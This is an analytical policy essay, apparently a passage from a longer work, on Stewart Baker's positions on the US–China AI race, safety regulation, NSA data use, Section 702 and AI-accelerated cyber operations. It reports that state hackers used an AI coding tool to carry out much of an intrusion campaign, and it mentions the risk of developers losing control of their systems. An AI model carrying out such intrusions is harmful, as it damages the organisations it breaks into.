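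Gladstone AI, a small American company, wrote the report for the State Department and published it in March 2024. The company warned that people could use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers could lose control of their systems. It said competition makes both dangers worse because a laboratory that stops to secure its models may fall behind its rivals.

The report recommended a new federal agency that would license the training and release of models above a set level of computing power. Congress would ban training above a higher level. The government would also consider making it illegal to publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, with prison as a possible penalty. Other proposals included more safety research, tighter controls on AI chips and an international agreement. Baker did not say which of these he rejected. He had accepted chip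 controls since 2022, so he probably meant the licensing scheme and the criminal penalties.

### Whether there is a race to lose

By then, the idea that the United States was in an AI race with China was well established in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that a federal commission led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt warned in 2021 that the country was unprepared for China's progress. The commission wanted more research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. At that time people cited the race to argue for government action, and only later to argue against regulation.

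One reason to doubt the premise comes from Baker's podcast, where Gus Hurwitz reviewed the race to build 5G mobile networks in December 2023. Many companies and governments had invested heavily because they feared Chinese domination and believed the industry's promise that 5G was the key to the future. By then the networks were widespread, but no one saw much benefit. According to the notes, it looked "like even the winners lost". Hurwitz drew this lesson, and Baker did not extend it to AI.

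An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that superpowers gain little from a temporary lead in an arms race, because rivals with the means to copy a new weapon soon do so, and digital technology is easier to copy than most weapons. The only lasting way to win would be to use the lead to disable the other country permanently.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made the strongest recent case for the opposite view on 8 June 2026. He said that "an FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the race, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, and the Gladstone report had proposed something similar for large models. Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months, "so really, every month counts". He conceded that Anthropic's Mythos model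 was "at the level of a cyber weapon", which partly answers Baker and Shapiro's question about multiplication.

The previous week, Trump had signed an order under which companies could voluntarily show certain advanced models to the government before release. Sacks also wanted a single set of federal rules in place of differing state laws. He had predicted in March, in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026), that Congress could pass one within months.

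His later statements depend less on China. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). That month he also urged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He preferred product liability to government approval. Europe had already adopted strict rules on product liability, due to start on 9 December 2026. But if every month counts, a company's voluntary delay reduces the US lead as much as an equally long delay caused by a regulator.

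At the end of November, David Sacks objected to a proposal to apply federal safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (FLOPs). Leading models use about 100 times as many. He argued that the low threshold would burden small developers and help rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Baker usually made the same kind of complaint, that a rule was badly drawn.

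### How much time rules would cost

The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates how much safety testing would add to the cost of training an AI model. Two nonprofits that work on safety testing have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, and a large company might pay $25 million to do the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told the author that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent.

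The estimate of 1 per cent of the cost covers modest testing requirements. If these also took 1 per cent of the time, they would delay the United States by less than four days a year. Sacks was attacking an approval process, which could hold up a model for months, so both men could be right.

Sacks's own estimates do not suggest that American rules were eroding the lead. In June 2025 he told technology executives that China was "maybe" three to six months behind, CIO Dive reported. A year later he said six to nine months, even though Congress had failed in the interim to pass a ten-year halt on state AI regulation. These are one man's guesses, so they cannot show that regulation is harmless.

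### Whether a short lead is worth having

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real, but denies the three other claims the policy depends on: that the lead will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the extra speed makes the country safer.

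He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. His argument about innovation is his weakest, since much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, whose benefits can take many years to appear. He also warns that unregulated AI would soon give adversaries better tools for information warfare, then put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually lead states to deploy systems they cannot control.

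Abiri and Sacks both think the American lead is short, but they draw opposite conclusions. Abiri thinks an advantage that disappears in months cannot justify giving up lasting protection, while Sacks thinks a narrow lead is a reason to move quickly. A defender of Baker's view could support Sacks with an argument from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Thiessen (2026) quotes Brose in the *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?* as saying that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up. The United States could always have answered a Soviet lead in missiles by building more of them, but better AI helps to build the next generation of AI, so the leader's advantage could keep growing. If so, 5G is a bad comparison, because a mobile network does not help engineers invent its successor.

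Brose's company sells AI-driven weapons, and his argument depends on AI improving itself faster than rivals can copy it. His argument also has little bearing on the battlefield in the near term. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that the U.S. lead is three to seven months and calls it effectively meaningless for military purposes, because armed forces need years to absorb new technology.

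Ben Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who think slower American development would let China win have misread Beijing's capabilities. His title refers to the late 1950s, when the United States led in long-range missiles but many Americans believed the Soviet Union did. Someone could agree that China is behind and still oppose a slowdown. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it trails in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, and therefore gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up.

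Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on how large that lead is. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the advantage that matters is computing power, and the United States has about nine times as much of it for AI as China. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. Such a country could slow its most advanced projects and still keep its overall advantage.

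Parrack considers whether China could pool its chips while American companies keep theirs apart, or whether export controls could fail during the slowdown. The second possibility matters to Baker's position because the chip controls he supported help preserve the advantage that would let Washington impose safety rules at home without losing its lead. A defender of Baker's view could cite the H200 sales that the Trump administration allowed in December 2025 as a reason to doubt that the advantage will last.

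## AI in intelligence work and cyber operations

Besides chips, developers of advanced AI need enormous collections of text and images to train their models. In the spring of 2024, Baker and his guests discussed whether the NSA, his old agency, could lawfully use such collections.

### Training data and the NSA

In the notes for 2 April 2024, Baker highlighted a story arguing that the NSA, traditionally a leader in computing, "may have to sit out the AI revolution". David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, attributed this to rules and traditions that limit intelligence agencies' access to data about Americans, since few training collections are free of such data. Baker repeated the explanation in *Taking AI Existential Risk Seriously*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy blog, crediting Kris and adding no analysis of his own.

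The main rules come from Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. Under the order, an agency may collect, keep or share information about Americans only by procedures that the attorney general has approved. Publicly available information is one of the permitted categories, so the order doesn't forbid training on web pages outright. But the procedures suit an analyst who starts with a foreign target and can explain why a particular American's details are worth keeping. Someone training a language model copies as much text as possible and cannot explain why the details of each of the millions of Americans in it are worth keeping.

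Deletion is also difficult because a model trained on a file may still reproduce parts of it after an agency erases the file at the end of its retention period. In January 2024, Baker and Justin Sherman discussed a *New York Times* article about this kind of leak. According to the notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast, they concluded that AI may have a privacy problem but that extracting a few email addresses from ChatGPT didn't prove it.

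Gilbert Herrera, the NSA's research director, said in an interview for Wired's *The NSA Warns That US Adversaries Free to Mine Private Data* that privacy law and the agency's budget would have kept it from building a model like ChatGPT. He saw more promise in commercial models, which could help the agency analyse intelligence and take apart cyber defences.

The agency has largely followed that course. In its technical journal, the NSA (2025) described work with the Georgia Tech Research Institute on using language models to forecast cyber threats. In May 2026 the Pentagon, of which the NSA is part, announced agreements with eight companies to make AI available on classified systems, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Reports in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. The agency could therefore take part in the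 AI revolution by using models that companies had already trained on data it would have struggled to collect itself.

AI suppliers can set conditions on how the government uses their products. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract in March 2026 to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and any use by the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

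### Buying Americans' data

Baker objected to rules that restrained American agencies but not their rivals. He objected mainly to Senator Ron Wyden's proposal to stop the agencies from buying personal data that China and Russia could still buy. In January 2024 he accused Wyden of misrepresenting the NSA's purchases of netflow, which records the connections between computers but not the content of messages. Baker said Wyden had left out the agency's statement that its "domestic" netflow covered communications with one end abroad. In March his guest Kurt Sanger explained how powerful advertising data is for intelligence. This data includes the locations that phone apps pass on.

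Civil liberties groups reply that buying data lets the government avoid getting a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements from the phone company. An agency that buys similar records from a broker doesn't compel anyone to hand them over, so it goes ahead without asking a judge. In the Congressional Record (2026), a senator described this as getting around the warrant requirement "by using a credit card". A few weeks earlier, the FBI's director had confirmed that the bureau was buying Americans' location data. The Project On Government Oversight wants Congress to stop agencies from buying anything they would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain.

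The House passed such a ban in 2024. The Senate voted on the same reform as an amendment to that year's Section 702 bill, according to Demand Progress (2026), but the bill became law without it. Wyden and others tried again in 2026. FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* quotes one defender of the purchases, who argued that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it to catch a child molester or a cartel leader.

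Baker responded to the warrant argument in February 2026, when Senator Chris Coons asked him whether Congress should close the loophole. In *Answers to Written Questions from Members of the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Baker (2026) opposed any law that restricted the US government more than companies, or more than foreign governments that buy data through those companies. He accepted that a company's use of the data is less likely to lead to an arrest, but he thought the government's purposes were far more important than "optimizing advertising yields". He wrote that if the country did not want certain data collected or sold, it should ban the practice for everyone.

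This is a good answer to the charge that government purchases are uniquely sinister, but a weak answer to the constitutional objection. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government but not advertisers, so the two-tier system he opposed is already part of American law. A general ban would satisfy both sides, yet he disliked the most promising attempt at broad privacy legislation. The Cyberlaw Podcast's notes from April 2024 called a bipartisan privacy bill "a disaster" for opponents of identity politics. His comparison with China has also weakened since April 2025, when the bulk data rule began to restrict sales to Chinese buyers.

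AI makes the dispute more important because it can piece together scattered records of movements and purchases, which reveal little separately. That work used to take an analyst's time. Just Security examines the risks when an agency gives it to a language model. Baker's answer to Coons does not mention this.

### Section 702 and the NSA's leadership

Under Section 702 the government collects the data itself. It targets foreigners abroad but also picks up messages from Americans in touch with them. Officials can later search, or "query", the stored messages for an American's name without a warrant.

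Baker (2026), in *Testimony of Stewart Baker on Renewal of Section 702 of FISA*, credited the program with exposing Chinese hackers in a network used by a major American transport hub. He compared a query to pressing Ctrl-F in a long document and argued that investigators had never needed a warrant to look again at what the government already lawfully held. He also argued that a warrant would delay officials when they needed to know quickly whether a foreign spy had recruited an American.

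Baker feared caution at the FBI more than abuse of Section 702 surveillance. The FBI's queries about Americans fell from nearly three million in 2020–21 to 5,518 in 2023–24, and he thought agents had become afraid to search. He compared this to the "wall" that separated intelligence from criminal investigation before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In August 2001, FBI lawyers refused to let intelligence about the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar reach the criminal investigators who had the resources to find him. Baker added in *It's Time to Renew Section 702 of FISA Permanently* (Lawfare, 2026) that Trump's officials had declassified "boatloads" of files in search of past abuses but had found no case in which the Biden administration used the program to harm Trump or his supporters.

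Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice disputed both his figures and his argument. According to Goitein (2026), the FBI had used an "advanced filter function" to find particular Americans' messages without counting the searches as queries, so the total of 5,518 may be too low. She also cited a federal privacy board, which had seen little evidence of value in almost five million FBI searches between 2019 and 2022. The warrant proposals make exceptions for emergencies, consent and cyber defence, which would cover many searches to protect the victims of Chinese hacking. Baker and Goitein disagree mainly about searches at the start of an inquiry, when an agent has a hunch but no evidence. Baker considered them ordinary police work, and Goitein called them fishing expeditions.

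The FBI's queries of Americans' data rose by about 35 per cent in 2025, to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). That is still a tiny fraction of the earlier volume. In his written answers, Baker said no significant problems had come to light since Congress tightened the rules in 2024. Less than a month later, on 17 March 2026, the court that oversees the program found major compliance problems, according to the senator's speech in the Congressional Record.

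The comparison with Ctrl-F assumes that an official types in a name. With a language model, an official could ask for anyone who fits a description, or for a summary of everything the database holds about a group of people. Just Security argues that such models would expand what the government can do with the messages and weaken the rules on how it uses them. The FBI and the Justice Department have already had trouble deciding what counts as a query, and AI would make the question harder. Baker suggested a "staircase" of searches. An agent would first learn only whether the database held anything relevant, then see who had contacted whom, and face stricter conditions before reading a message. Baker didn't discuss how this would work with AI.

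In April 2025 President Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, and his deputy after the activist Laura Loomer accused them of disloyalty. Baker knew Haugh and doubted the charge. In a PBS interview, *Trump abruptly shakes up NSA leadership amid pressure from right-wing activist*, he was more concerned about adversaries than about allies. He warned that a foreign government could try to widen the rift between the president and the agency by persuading Trump that the whole NSA was disloyal and that he should let Section 702 expire.

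Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 after a bipartisan group of senators, including seven Republicans, blocked its renewal in response to Trump's nomination of Bill Pulte as director of national intelligence, according to Reason's *Stephen Miller and Pete Hegseth Are Wildly Misleading About Section 702* (2026). By then the White House was pressing for renewal. The outcome better fits Baker's other warning to senators, that a divided Congress should not have to find a bipartisan majority every few years to keep the program going. A lapse doesn't necessarily end collection at once. In March 2024, Baker and Adam Hickey expected a court certification to keep the program running into the following year if Congress failed to act.

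### Volt Typhoon and deterrence

Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure, including water systems, to be able to disrupt it in a crisis. The hackers hid their location by sending their traffic through poorly protected routers in American homes and small offices. In December 2023, with a court's approval, the US government took control of a batch of these routers and cut the hackers off. It announced the operation at the end of January 2024.

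In February Baker and his guests doubted that the router operation would achieve much. A router became vulnerable again once its owner restarted it, and the operation reached only routers within American jurisdiction. Baker thought the government's routine measures did not match its "hair-on-fire talk" about the threat. The next month he wondered how understaffed water companies could defeat a foreign state's hackers. The government had little power to make them improve, because a court challenge had stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from stretching its existing authority to cover their cybersecurity.

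In the episode notes of 20 February, Baker compared the intrusions to "logical land mines". The notes also recommend that the United States and other countries with strong hacking forces plant such weapons "liberally" in China's networks. This was probably Baker's own view, since the notes are written in his first person and present the idea without crediting a guest.

The case for it is that the United States cannot defend thousands of small utilities, but it can threaten to do the same damage in return. In The CyberWire's *Caveat 8.14.25* (2025), the hosts discussed a similar plan to put "cyber bombs" in an adversary's ports, which co-host Ben Yelin likened to the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. But a government can display a missile without weakening it, whereas if Washington showed Beijing where it had hidden malicious code, Chinese engineers would remove the code. American officials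 could instead hint that such weapons exist without giving details, but then Chinese leaders might not believe them.

Hidden code also makes a crisis more dangerous. A defender who finds it can't easily tell whether the intruder wants to deter an attack or is preparing one, and an intruder who expects to lose access has a reason to strike first. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly describes cyber conflict as hard to deter, with participants who have trouble signalling their intentions and weapons that are likely to be used in a first strike. The paper also observes that such conflicts have escalated within cyberspace but not yet beyond it, so the risk of a wider war remains unproven.

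Baker's own notes give a reason to doubt how frightening cyberweapons are. In January 2024 he observed that Russia had been "surprisingly bad" at using software flaws to seriously damage infrastructure, even in Ukraine. After Ukraine's largest telecoms company was attacked, it seemed to spend less on repairs than on winning back customers. If Russia struggled to do such damage in wartime, American code in Chinese networks might not worry Beijing enough to change its plans.

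On balance, his proposal would give Washington a way to retaliate, but it is a doubtful way to prevent an attack and would leave American water companies as exposed as before. A July 2025 law has since provided $1 billion over four years for offensive cyber operations, mainly for the command responsible for the Indo-Pacific, according to SecDev's *Outsourcing Cyber War*. The same law cut about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence.

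### Software flaws and AI-run attacks

When a company patches a flaw in its software, attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what the flaw was and attack customers who have not yet installed the patch. In January 2024 Hickey told Baker he was worried by how quickly attackers were doing this. Baker first wondered how long the patch system could last, then decided it was "already unsustainable; we just don't have anything to replace it".

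AI has since sped up the discovery of software flaws. A model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Through most of 2025 the reported totals stayed in single or double digits, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. In April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mythos Preview also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

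Attackers were already using weaker models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets, and it identified them with high confidence as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The AI did much of the hacking itself and got into a few of the targets, according to the company's account in Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker*. Uren (2025) argued that such tools favour China because they help attackers who want to hack everything and don't mind being noticed, while Western agencies prefer to move slowly. Baker had complained about a similar imbalance, but he blamed American law rather than the habits Uren described. Baker has no known comments on AI-run hacking.

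Faster discovery of flaws puts more strain on the patch system that Baker already thought unsustainable. Each flaw that AI finds needs a patch, which gives attackers another clue. A model that can write working attacks also shortens the time customers have to install the fix. But defenders can use the same models to find flaws before anyone attacks them, so the advantage depends largely on who gets the strongest models first.

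Open-source software, which anyone can inspect and contribute to, is also vulnerable to sabotage. In April 2024 Baker discussed hackers who had worked their way into a small project and planted a back door that almost reached every version of the Linux operating system. He thought all such projects shared this "strategic vulnerability". Auditing code with AI may help find planted code as well as honest mistakes, but it can't stop an attacker from winning the trust of a project's volunteers.
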